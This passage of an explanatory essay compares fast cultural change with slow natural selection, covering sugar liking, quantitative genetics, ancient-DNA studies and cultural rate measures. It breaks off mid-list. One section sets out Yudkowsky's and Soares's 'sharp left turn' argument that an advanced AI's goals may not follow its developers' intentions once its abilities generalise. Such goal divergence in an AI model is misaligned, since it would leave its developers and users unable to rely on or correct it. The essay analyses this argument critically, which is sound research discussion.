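# Natural selection, fast cultural change and the drift of human values, and whether AI training has a similar gap

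## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Natural selection is the process by which some gene variants become more common, and others rarer, because their carriers leave different numbers of surviving offspring. Over a very long time, it produced human drives, the innate sources of reward and aversion such as hunger, pain and sexual desire. Yet many people now act on those drives in ways that leave them fewer descendants than they could have; the usual example is sex with contraception. One explanation is that selection needs many generations to alter a drive, while culture transformed the conditions of human life in a few thousand years, with much of the change in the last few hundred. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence take this history as a precedent. Training may give an AI system values that suit one set of conditions, and the system may then encounter very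 different ones.

### The case of sugar

Newborns suck and make pleased faces when they taste something sweet, and experiments cited in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025) suggest that fetuses like sweetness too. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes this liking as an if–then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. The rule was useful where food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit.

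The rule contains nothing about reproduction. In the past, sweetness was correlated with calories, calories with survival, and survival with offspring, so sweetness could serve as a proxy. A proxy is something pursued in place of the real target because the two used to go together. The target here is inclusive fitness, which is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations, both through its own offspring and through its effect on its relatives' offspring. For example, a woman can increase her inclusive fitness by feeding her sister's children, even if she has none of her own.

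Sugar is now cheap, and people drink a lot of it. In *Burdens of type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease attributable to sugar-sweetened beverages*, Lara-Castor, O'Hearn and colleagues (2025) used 450 dietary surveys of 2.9 million people in 118 countries to estimate that the average adult drank 2.6 eight-ounce servings of sugary drinks a week in 2020. Among the most populous countries, the average ranged from 0.2 servings in India, China and Bangladesh to 17.4 in Colombia. The researchers attribute 2.2 million new cases of type 2 diabetes that year to these drinks, about a tenth of all new cases. The figures come from a model that combines the surveys with risk estimates from other studies, and they do not prove cause and effect.

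Culture, with the trade and wealth that come with it, can explain a gap as wide as the one between India and Colombia, which inborn taste can hardly account for. Cultural evolution is change in the ideas, skills and norms of a population as people invent, copy and drop them. It produced sugar refining, advertising and the habit of serving a soft drink with lunch. Culture also gives people learned values, which are things they come to care about through experience. These values build on the drives but are not fixed by them. Someone who gives up soft drinks to stay slim, for example, acts on a learned value and against a drive.

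Biologists call this an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that helped in the environment where it evolved does harm in a changed one. According to Lloyd, Wilson and Sober's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024), anyone who alleges a mismatch has to identify a trait, the ancestral environment in which it evolved, and a new environment in which it does relative harm. (Their definition is a little wider, since it includes traits that were neutral or even harmful in the ancestral environment.) Their clearest example involves insects that breed in water and find it by the polarised light it reflects. Solar panels give off the same cue more strongly than water does, so the insects prefer the panels and lay their eggs on them. When researchers added white borders that do not polarise light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive. Sugar fits the same pattern, because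 the liking for sweetness evolved in an environment that offered fruit, and the new environment offers far sweeter food.

Sugar, the standard example, illustrates well how a mismatch arises, but it is poor evidence that mismatches leave people with fewer descendants. Lloyd, Wilson and Sober count harm to either fitness or welfare, and a disease of old age may cause much suffering while hardly affecting how many children people have. Lara-Castor and colleagues estimate that diabetes cases due to sugary drinks are most frequent at ages 45 to 49, at 601 per million adults, against 301 per million at ages 25 to 29. Heart disease and stroke are skewed much more strongly towards old age. Evolutionary medicine would predict this pattern, because selection produces bodies good enough for reproduction but less than ideal for long-term health, a principle that *The Evolutionary Misfit* (2025) traces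 to Randolph Nesse and George Williams in the early 1990s. To show that mismatches reduce the number of descendants, the argument has to rely on contraception and small families.

### The premises

Put generally, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection tuned human drives to cues that once went together with inclusive fitness.
2. Culture changed the environment, and in the new environment some of those cues no longer go together with fitness.
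3. Culture did this faster than selection could retune the drives.
4. So people who follow their drives now behave in ways that depart from what would serve their fitness.

The first two premises are enough to produce a departure when the change happens. The third explains why the departure is still there. It describes a speed mismatch, in which something changes faster than the process that should correct for it can respond. The lag is the uncorrected distance between a trait's present average and the value that would now be best for fitness.

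Yong and colleagues give the dates on which the third premise usually rests. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, industry about 250 and information technology about 50. At 25 years per generation, those are 480, 10 and 2 generations ago, and they say adaptations typically take thousands of generations. In a more recent example, Lara-Castor and colleagues estimate that the share of new diabetes cases due to sugary drinks in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 12.7% in 1990 to 21.5% in 2020, roughly one generation. But the premise shouldn't be assumed for every trait, since the ability to digest milk in adulthood evolved at least twice, in Europe and in Africa, after people took up dairying. In *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, Longman and Shaw (2025) present the general claim that industrialisation may be outpacing the human capacity to adapt as a possibility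 that still needs experimental tests.

Two cases show what the third premise can and cannot support. The first, the enzyme RuBisCO, shows that a mismatch can persist even when selection has had plenty of time to correct it. Plants and many microbes use RuBisCO to fix carbon. It evolved when the atmosphere held almost no oxygen, and oxygen reacts with it in a way that harms the organism. Lloyd, Wilson and Sober describe how, over the immense time since, the enzyme stayed as it was while other traits evolved to limit the damage.

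The other case is farming. Longman and Shaw call the domestication of plants and animals exceptionally fast by evolutionary standards. It changed diet, settlement and social life together, and populations grew. Longman and Shaw suggest that farming may have spread because it promoted reproduction. Culture changed quickly in this case, but the old drives kept working, at least as measured by numbers of descendants. Rapid change alone does not break the tie between a cue and fitness, so the break has to be stated separately, in the second premise.

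### Three meanings of "value drift"

People use the phrase "value drift" for at least three different events, and the argument concerns only some of them.

The drives themselves may change, for example if a population's newborns liked sweetness less than their ancestors did. Such a genetic change takes generations.

Learned values may change while the drives stay the same. A society may come to admire thinness, or to see two children as the right number to have. Such a change can spread through a population within one lifetime.

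Alternatively, the same drives may produce different behaviour because the world has changed. The insect on the solar panel has the same preference its ancestors had, and perhaps a person who enjoys sex and takes the pill does too.

Research on sweetness separates these better than most. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (2025) randomly assigned adults to six months of low, regular or high exposure to sweet-tasting food. According to the abstract that Nestle (2026) reproduces, sweet foods and drinks supplied between 10 and 45% of calories. Participants' liking for sweetness did not change, and afterwards they returned to their earlier intake of sweet food. Industry helped to fund the trial, so other evidence is needed. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* (Simionescu, Lupu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of trials and cohort studies found no consistent sign that exposure raises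 the general liking for sweetness, though the studies' methods differed considerably. In one cohort, infants' exposure to sweet food rose sharply between 3 and 12 months of age but was unrelated to how much they liked sweetness.

Simionescu and colleagues cite an American study of drinking habits, in which children who had any sugary drinks as infants had more than twice the odds of drinking them daily at age six. Family circumstances may explain part of this association. Taken with the trial, though, it suggests that upbringing and surroundings shape the habit while the underlying liking stays much the same.

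The speed argument requires human drives to have stayed nearly the same for far longer than any trial can cover. If the best value of a trait for fitness moves by an amount *k* each generation, and selection moves the population's average towards it by an amount *r*, the lag grows by *k* − *r* per generation. Selection never stops altogether, so the argument requires only that *r* be small compared with *k*. If selection had kept pace, no lag would have built up and the third premise would be false. If the drives had moved a long way in some other direction, the new drives, rather than the changed environment, might explain the departure from fitness. The dietary studies test whether a person's liking shifts with experience, so finding out whether the genes behind a drive shifted over 480 generations requires genetic evidence.

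Learned values, unlike the drives, can change as fast as culture does, and these changes add to the departure from fitness even if the drives stay the same. The fall in family size may well involve both, since contraception lets people satisfy an old desire for sex without having children, and opinions about how many children are enough have also changed.

### How the argument entered the AI debate

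A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input into output. During training, a program scores the model's output with a formula called a loss function, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This method is called gradient descent. After deployment, when the trained model is released for use, the weights usually stay fixed until the developers train a new version. But the model's behaviour can still change a good deal, because its context changes. The context is the instructions, conversation and documents that the model is working from. Often there is also a changing memory, made up of notes that software stores outside the weights and later adds to the context. In *"Sharp Left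 Turn" discourse*, written when OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was new, Byrnes observed that the publicly available models could accumulate learning only in the context and in training, whereas a person who sees that an idea makes no sense can remove it from their permanent store of knowledge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this evolutionary history to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He treats natural selection as a slow outer loop that shapes a learner, and human thought and culture as the faster learning inside that loop. In item 15, the speed argument, he predicts that a sharp gain in an AI's abilities would break many of the conditions that keep its goals matched to its developers' intentions (its alignment) at once. He bases this on human history. He places farming about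 40,000 years into a 50,000-year "takeoff" of early modern humans, which was itself very quick relative to natural selection, and notes that farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from fitness. The separation came late, when advanced technology, including contraception, arrived "in one very fast burst". He adds that people also began to reflect on themselves more and that culture began to program them more.

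That passage mixes two of the meanings of drift, since contraception lets old drives produce new behaviour, while programming by culture changes learned values. The timing is also hard to explain by speed alone. If the whole takeoff was too fast for selection, then selection was too slow for 40,000 years in which, by Yudkowsky's account, nothing important broke. The final burst added inventions that cut the link between drives and offspring. Speed helps explain why selection has not repaired the damage and why so many assumptions failed together, but not why they failed when they did.

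Item 16 is a different argument, and Yudkowsky considers it sufficient by itself. Humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness, although selection "trained" them on nothing else. He concludes that optimising a system hard on an exact target does not make that target the system's own goal. This argument does not depend on the speed of change. Some readers doubt that selection resembles gradient descent, and he replies that human evolution is the only observed case of an outer loop producing general intelligence. That is true, but it also means that the evidence consists of one case.

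Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, named this prediction the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The turn is the moment when an AI's abilities spread to many domains far beyond its training and its alignment does not spread with them. His human parallel starts with apes that eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and that cannot reason about fitness. Their descendants can reason about it, but they do not start eating and mating for the sake of fitness. They invent condoms, and they resist anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food. Soares's explanation is that systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so their abilities tend to converge on the same general skills, while no comparable force pulls their goals towards those their developers intended.

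Soares's post is often read alongside Yudkowsky's item 15, but its argument doesn't depend on the claim that culture outran selection. He mentions culture only in a reply he expects from critics, that the invention of culture may be what lifted humans above other animals, and he declines to pursue the point. He argues that human drives were proxies for fitness from the start and that intelligence did not turn them into a wish for fitness, which is much closer to item 16. Whether slow selection or indirect drives explain more of the human case is disputed. The answer matters for AI because more frequent correction would address the first problem but might do little about the second.

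Byrnes offers a way to connect the two accounts. In his view, humans acquired the ability to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them, and the results amounted to a "massive self-generated distribution shift". A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learner faces and those that shaped it. People used the same general abilities that selection had favoured to create ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, none of which existed in the ancestral environment.

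## How fast selection can change a drive

The speed argument compares the rate of cultural change with the slower rate of natural selection, which biologists can quantify. Their theory predicts how far a trait's average should move in one generation under selection of a given strength. DNA from ancient skeletons shows how fast gene variants actually became more or less common while people took up farming, metalworking and city life.

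### The breeder's equation

A farmer who wants heavier hens breeds from the heaviest. The chicks grow up heavier than the old flock's average but lighter than their parents, because some of the parents owed their weight to good feeding, which chicks do not inherit. The breeder's equation states the relation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per offspring, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. The response, *R*, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

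The equation also applies when no farmer is selecting the parents. Suppose people with a stronger desire for children have more of them, so that the average parent's desire, counting each parent once per child, is 0.1 standard deviations above the population's average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and about two thirds of a population usually lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If the heritability is 0.5, the average desire rises by 0.05 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a rise of one standard deviation takes 20 generations, or 580 years if each generation lasts 29 years.

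Those inputs are invented, but experiments on animals have produced faster change. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) cites laboratory fruit flies whose bristle counts rose by 13 to 19 standard deviations in 75 to 90 generations. Such experiments typically remove 80 to 95% of the animals in each generation and then restore the numbers, which does not happen in nature. Still, they show that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range in fewer generations than have passed since farming began. Yong and colleagues' figure of thousands of generations for a typical adaptation probably fits building a new trait better than strengthening or weakening an old one.

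### Following a moving target

In the earlier formula, the lag grows by *k* − *r* per generation, and *r*, the speed at which selection moves the average, is fixed. In the standard model, *r* rises with the lag. Russell Lande, Michael Lynch and Reinhard Bürger developed this model in the 1990s, and *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews it.

The model starts with a population whose average is at the best value, so selection doesn't move it in either direction. The best value then starts to move at a steady *k* standard deviations per generation. As the population falls behind, members nearer the new best value leave more offspring, and their advantage increases with the lag, *L*, between the average and the best value. The lag therefore grows until selection moves the average by *k* standard deviations per generation, and then stays constant.

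Two quantities fix that distance. *V*A is the part of the trait's variance that selection can work on, and it equals the heritability if the trait is measured in standard deviations. *V*s describes how gently fitness falls away on either side of the best value, so a large *V*s means weak selection. Selection moves the average by *V*A × *L*/*V*s each generation. Setting this equal to *k* gives Lynch and Lande's result, which *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* states in the same form:

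*L* = *k* × *V*s / *V*A

The lag lowers the logarithm of average fitness by about *L*²/(2*V*s). When this reduction is small, it nearly equals the proportion of offspring lost.

If *V*A = 0.5 and *V*s = 20, a population one standard deviation from the best value loses about 2.5% of its offspring. If the best value moves by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, the steady lag is 0.4 standard deviations and reduces log fitness by 0.004, which is hardly noticeable. If it moves by 0.1, the lag is 4 and the reduction is 0.4, a loss of about a third of all offspring. A tenfold increase in speed makes the reduction a hundred times larger because it is proportional to the square of the lag.

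How much lag remains today depends on when the change happened. With the same numbers, *V*A/*V*s is 0.025, so selection removes 2.5% of the remaining lag in each generation. If the best value jumps once and then stays constant, half of the lag is gone in about 27 generations, or 800 years. Practically no lag would remain today from a jump at the start of farming, but about four fifths would remain from a jump at the start of industry. If selection were weaker, with *V*s at 200 instead of 20, about a third of the lag from the start of farming would remain.

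So the model strongly supports the third premise of the speed argument for recent changes, but supports it much less for old ones. The model also simplifies by holding the genetic variance constant and treating the trait alone. A gene that affects one drive may affect several others, and selection on those can slow the correction or speed it up.

### Why a lagging population can survive

If change is fast enough, the model's population dies out. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* defines the critical lag as the distance at which a population only just replaces itself. The critical rate is the speed of change that produces this lag. In the example above, a population that grows by half each generation when well adapted would stop growing at *k* = 0.1 and shrink under any faster change. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that the population then dies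 out because even its best-adapted members have low fitness.

They consider 0.1 standard deviations per generation a fair rule of thumb for the fastest genetic change that can be sustained. Pagel and colleagues conclude that the limit for most species is lower, at no more than 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation. They simulated nearly 120,000 populations, drawing the heritability, mutation and strength of selection from surveys of wild species, and let the best trait value move for up to 240,000 generations. Only 5.1% of the populations survived to the end. Each simulated population had 1,000 members. Human populations have been far larger, and according to Kopp and Matuszewski, genetic variance in a large population can rise as much as fourfold once the best trait value starts to move, so the human limit may be somewhat higher.

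Yet humans multiplied through the fastest changes in their history, partly because a population's survival depends on absolute fitness (how many offspring people leave on average), while genetic change depends on relative fitness (how many offspring some people leave compared with others). A clean water supply that saves every child in a town, whatever their genes, raises absolute fitness without changing relative fitness. The town can then survive a lag between its genes and its environment that would once have been fatal.

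Learning also helps through plasticity, which is an individual's adjustment to its surroundings without genetic change. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* adds plasticity to the model. Suppose that the best way to behave shifts by 0.1 standard deviations per generation and people make up 80% of each shift by learning. Genetic change then has to make up only the remaining 0.02. With the earlier values, the steady lag falls from 4 to 0.8, and the loss of fitness from 0.4 to 0.016. But plasticity also slows genetic change, because selection is weaker when people have already adjusted. Culture can therefore keep a population alive and growing while its drives stay poorly matched to its surroundings, so the growth of the human population is not evidence that human drives kept up.

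### What ancient DNA shows

The best evidence that selection has changed humans substantially in the past 10,000 years comes from *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, which Akbari, Perry and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026. Until recently, most geneticists thought selection had done little in that time. The team analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years, produced new data for 10,016 of them, and added 6,438 modern people for comparison.

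Migration makes selection hard to detect. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea moved into Europe and contributed 40 to 80% of the ancestry of later populations, which shifted the frequency of almost every variant at once. Akbari and colleagues therefore modelled how closely each person was related to every other, then tested whether the date at which people lived still helped to predict how common each variant was. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, David Reich, who leads the laboratory, compared the region to an archipelago of small populations, each fairly isolated for a few centuries between migrations. If the same variant becomes more common in Britain, Hungary and Italy, selection is the likely cause.

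By this test, selection in a steady direction accounts for only about 2% of all changes in frequency. Even so, the researchers found 479 places in the genome, or loci, where they put the probability of such selection above 99%. The largest earlier count in a single study was 21. Outside a dense cluster of immune genes, the selection coefficient *s* at these loci ranged from 0.43% to 4.3%, with a median of 0.86%. Since weak selection is harder to detect, the median for all selected variants is probably lower.

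How long does a variant with such an advantage take to spread? In the simplest case, an advantage of *s* multiplies the variant's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by about 1 + *s* in each generation. The number of generations it needs to go from frequency *p*₀ to frequency *p*₁ is then

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))]

Going from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. At *s* = 0.86% the formula gives 534 generations. But Akbari and colleagues measure time in units of two generations, so a coefficient on their scale moves the logarithm of the odds by only *s*/2 per generation, and every spread time doubles. (This is what happens if *s* is the advantage of carrying two copies of a variant and one copy gives half of it.) Corrected in this way, and with their generation of 29 years, the results are:

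| Selection coefficient | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86% (median) | about 1,070 | about 31,000 |
| 4.3% (highest) | about 214 | about 6,200 |

A rare variant would need a selection coefficient above roughly 2.2% to have reached half the population since farming began. Fairly common variants could still change a good deal in frequency. At the median coefficient, a variant that started at 10% would reach about a third in 10,000 years.

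Traits that depend on thousands of genes can change without any single variant becoming common, because small shifts in how common many variants are add up. Akbari and colleagues looked for such changes using polygenic scores, which add up the variants a person carries, weighting each by its association with a trait in large studies of living people. Of the 563 sets of associations they tried, 44 showed a significant trend on all three of their tests. Over 10,000 years, the average score for body fat fell by 1.04 standard deviations and the score for schizophrenia by 0.74. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 and the score for household income by 1.12.

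A shift of one standard deviation in 10,000 years is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, roughly a tenth of the rate that Pagel and colleagues consider sustainable. The comparison is rough because one figure refers to a genetic score and the other to a trait, but it suggests that selection on these people was well below its limit. If their drives changed little, the reason is probably not that selection is generally unable to act within 10,000 years.

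### How far the findings can be trusted

Outside geneticists accept some of these results more readily than others. Sasha Gusev of Harvard Medical School, who has doubts about the statistical methods, told *The New York Times* that the findings "still require a leap of faith" (Zimmer 2026). The median raw test score was 4.75 times what chance alone should give under the usual assumptions, far too high to take at face value. Akbari and colleagues instead set their threshold using trait associations in living people. Variants with higher selection scores are more often associated with some trait, but the rate levels off at about five times that of random variants. They took the score where it levels off as the threshold above which nearly every signal is real. Their simulations support this method, but the count of 479 depends on it.

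They also estimate that there were at least 3,800 separate cases of selection. They found signals at 7,689 loci, expect half of them to be false, and count the other half. Graham Coop of the University of California, Davis, told Zimmer that the evidence begins to weaken here, because many of those variants may have become more common for reasons other than selection. Iain Mathieson, who led the same laboratory's first survey of this kind in 2015, finds the polygenic results less convincing than those for single variants.

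The polygenic results matter most for drives, since behaviour rarely depends on one gene. Akbari and colleagues also tested which kinds of trait their strongest signals were linked to. In the table below, an enrichment of 1 means the selected regions contribute no more to a trait than expected from their share of the genome.

| Kind of trait | Number of traits | Enrichment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
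| Blood, immunity, inflammation | 20 | 5.68 (3.12–8.24) |
| Heart and metabolism | 20 | 2.07 (1.27–2.87) |
| Life history and reproduction | 7 | 1.89 (0.92–2.86) |
| Behaviour | 13 | 1.23 (0.99–1.46) |
| Mental, psychiatric and nervous | 13 | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) |

For behaviour, mental traits and reproduction, the interval includes 1, so the researchers detected no enrichment. Reich argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast that this does not show that selection changed bodies but not minds. In his explanation, a few genes with strong effects shape much of immunity, while very many genes with weak effects shape behaviour, so a test that picks out strongly selected variants will miss most of those that affect behaviour. The schizophrenia score fits this explanation, because its trend disappears only after 825 loci are removed. Reich is probably right that the table does not rule out selection on behaviour,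 but the evidence for it then has to come from the polygenic scores, which Mathieson doubts.

Another weakness of those scores is that they predict traits in modern societies. The score for smoking has fallen for 10,000 years, yet Europeans have smoked tobacco for only about 460 years, as Zimmer notes. Selection must have acted on some other effect of the same variants, and nobody knows what it was. The score for years of schooling has the same problem, since there were no schools for most of the period. Reich speculates that it may reflect a willingness to delay rewards, or the age at which women have their first child. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns against concluding that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, adds that the neighbouring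 variants a score relies on may have combined differently in ancient populations, so the score may estimate their traits badly.

Some checks supported the study's finding. When Akbari and colleagues recalculated the schooling score using associations measured in East Asia, the upward trend in West Eurasia remained. Errors about European ancestry can't easily explain that, because the two regions' populations have been separate for so long. A comparison within families, which removes most differences of background, also supported the finding, but more weakly.

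These data come from one region, but data from a second now support the general pattern. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues applied the method to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia and found 40 significant signals, again concentrated in immunity and metabolism. The trends in East and West were highly correlated, both for single variants and for complex traits. The study found fewer signals than the western one largely because its sample was smaller. Africa will be harder to study because DNA survives poorly in hot climates.

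### Milk, and selection that culture creates

Mammals normally stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, some time after weaning. In several human populations, variants near the lactase gene keep production going for life, a trait known as lactase persistence. The trait was of no use to adults until people kept dairy animals. It then let them digest milk, which could keep them alive in a famine, and the variants spread. Hawks reports no selection for lactase persistence in cultures where dairy animals were unimportant.

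Here, culture changed first and created the advantage that selection then acted on. The genetic change probably influenced culture in turn. People who could digest milk had more reason to keep herds, and Hawks argues that herding peoples left more descendants at some times and places partly because some of them carried the variants. Biologists call this mutual influence gene–culture coevolution.

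Parents taught their children to keep dairy animals for thousands of years, so a variant that helped in one century also helped in the next. By contrast, selection on a variant of the immune gene TYK2 reversed. The variant, which greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies, rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. Akbari and colleagues suggest that different diseases were common at different times. Selection was strong in both periods, but the fall undid much of the rise. Fast cultural change therefore hinders selection most when it keeps changing direction, while a single large change that lasts, like dairying, can clearly change the genome.

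Culture can also relieve the pressure it creates. Fermenting milk into cheese or yoghurt removes much of the lactose, so people without the variants can eat dairy too. In the moving-target model, cheese-making is a form of plasticity that narrows the gap genes would otherwise have to close.

On the whole, the new ways of living seem to have sped up selection. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age, which began roughly 5,000 years ago, than among hunter-gatherers and early farmers. Reich explains this as a form of evolutionary mismatch. People whose ancestors had been hunter-gatherers now lived in dense settlements, close to their animals and exposed to each other's infections, and selection was adapting them to these conditions. In this case the mismatch also strengthened selection, as the model predicts when the lag grows,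 whereas the speed argument usually treats mismatch as the result of selection failing to keep up.

### What this allows one to say about drives

The claim that selection was too slow holds for the past few centuries. In the roughly nine generations since industry began, selection at the median strength found in the ancient DNA would raise a variant's frequency from 50% to 51%, and selection at the highest strength would raise it to about 55%. Reich said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he and his colleagues looked for signs of selection and found none in the genomes of about 30,000 African Americans, whose ancestors had met an extreme change of environment. He pointed out that about five generations of selection at 2% would add up to only 10%, too little to detect. Modern contraception is even more recent, so selection has had almost no time to respond to it, even though people still differ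 in how many children they have.

The claim is much weaker over the whole period since farming began. Selection had time to move a heritable trait by a standard deviation or more, and if the polygenic scores can be taken at face value, it moved several traits. Of these, body fat is perhaps the closest to a drive. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a tendency to store fat helped hunter-gatherers when food was scarce but became harmful once people produced their own food. A score for body fat may combine appetite with metabolism, so its decline doesn't show that hunger weakened. But it does suggest that selection had begun to correct a dietary mismatch long before modern diets. The decline also makes it risky to assume, as Byrnes does, that 5,000 generations bring little genetic change.

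Social drives may have shifted too. Hawks argues that the people of 10,000 years ago who left the most descendants were those who made larger groups work, put up with poor new foods and tended half-wild animals. Gene variants even slightly associated with those choices would have spread. This is plausible, but he offers no genetic test of it. None of the trends in the ancient DNA directly measures sexual desire, the desire for status or the pleasure of sweetness.

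Suppose each of these drives moved by a full standard deviation, which is a generous assumption. The average person today would then have a stronger drive than 84% of people did 10,000 years ago, or a weaker one than 84% if the drive had declined. That is a large change compared with the differences between people, but some people 10,000 years ago already had drives that strong or that weak. Their hunger was still a desire for food, and their lust a desire for sex. Selection at the observed rates could strengthen or weaken a drive in the time since people began to settle, but nothing in the ancient DNA suggests that it gave any drive a new object.

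## How fast culture changes, and by what measure

The moving-target model requires a value for *k*, the distance that the best value of a drive moves in each generation. Discussions of the speed argument usually include only the less precise claim that culture changes thousands of times faster than genes. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast," the ecologist Zachary Wood said in a statement that Nautilus quotes. The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a figure of 100,000 times, but it refers to learning steps and isn't comparable. Few people have tried to measure the ratio of cultural to genetic rates of change, and their results range from about 1 to about 300.

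There are good reasons to expect culture to change faster than genes. The anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, points out that people improve tools on purpose and pass on the improvements, whereas mutations are random. People can also learn from anyone, while genes pass only from parent to child. But he gives examples of slow cultural change and fast biological change too. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia kept using the same kind of tiny stone tools for at least 3,000 years, and Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. The finches of the Galápagos, by contrast, change measurably from one year to the next.

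### Darwins and haldanes

Comparing a sword with a finch requires a common unit. The darwin, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1949, measures proportional change. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) per million years:

*d* = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the trait's average at the start and at the end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. Suppose the walls of a village's pots thicken from 5 to 6 millimetres in a century. The logarithm of 6/5 is about 0.18 and Δ*t* is 0.0001, so the rate is about 1,800 darwins. Such a rate can't last, because after 10,000 years the walls would be some 400 kilometres thick.

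The haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Pagel and colleagues' limit for sustained genetic change is 0.02 to 0.04 haldanes. This unit suits the speed argument better because it compares a change with the variation that selection has to work on. But it is awkward for culture, because the rate depends on what counts as a generation. If the village's pots have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, they thickened by one standard deviation in four human generations of 25 years, which is 0.25 haldanes. But if potters copy last year's pots, a generation of pots lasts one year, and the same change is only 0.01 haldanes. Perreault chose darwins partly for this reason and partly because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations.

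### Why short periods look fast

In both units, measured rates are higher over short periods than over long ones. Perreault describes two causes. First, changes often reverse, so a beak that grows in some years and shrinks in others shows rapid change over one year and hardly any over fifty. Second, traits have limits. An arrowhead can only get so long before it stops being useful, so over longer periods a limited amount of change is divided by more time.

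*Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) shows that measurement error has the same effect. An error doesn't grow with the time between two measurements. A 1% error in an average therefore produces a spurious rate of about 10,000 darwins if the measurements are a year apart, and about 10 if they are 1,000 years apart. To find out how much of the pattern this could explain, O'Meara and Beaulieu took five biological datasets, randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time periods, and recalculated the rates. The shuffled data looked almost the same as the real data. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations of body size, a curve fitted to the real rates explained 86.9% of their variation, and curves fitted to shuffled rates explained 85.6% on average.

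So two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they cover similar lengths of time. For example, *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations* reports changes of up to 0.126 haldanes in an invasive plant between 1994 and 2005. That is three times Pagel and colleagues' upper limit, but their limit applies to change sustained over thousands of generations. The same effect may partly explain why culture seems to have sped up, since archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely than old ones.

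### Artefacts against animal bodies

Perreault collected 573 rates of change in artefacts and compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. The artefact rates cover simple dimensions such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pottery walls, the diameter of clay-pipe stems and the depth of pit houses, mostly from North America. On average, artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins and animals at 3,187, but the periods of observation differed. He therefore fitted a line to each group, relating rate to period, and compared the lines at the same period:

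| Period | Artefacts | Animal bodies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins (a change of 2.2%) | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 darwins (42%) | 60.9 darwins (6%) | 5.7 |

Perreault's lines meet at a period of about a month, where both predict a change of roughly 1%. Measurement error could easily produce a change of that size, so the ratio of 1.5 over one year is weak evidence about the true rates. If the errors are similar in both groups, they probably make culture's lead look smaller than it is. The ratio over 1,000 years is more reliable because it is based on much larger changes, but it is still far below the thousands. The ratio grows by a little more than half each time the period becomes ten times longer, so it would be about 9 over 10,000 years.

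However, many of the animals breed much faster than people. Perreault repeated the comparison using rates of change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years and leaving out the fossils, which lack good estimates of generation time. The coefficients he published imply that artefacts change about 35 times as fast as animal bodies over one year and about 42 times as fast over 1,000 years. This comparison is fairer for the speed argument because human genes are the ones that would have to keep up with human culture.

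Even this estimate may understate how fast culture changes. When a style of pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or newcomers replaced them. Perreault used sequences in which a population appeared to have stayed in one place, and he thinks this may have left out some of the fastest changes. He also doubts how far his results extend to social norms and institutions, which are much closer to values than pottery is.

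### Songs, novels and cars

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues published a comparison that used modern culture. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists their material:

- 17,094 songs from the American charts, 1960–2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950–2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840–1890
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960–2008

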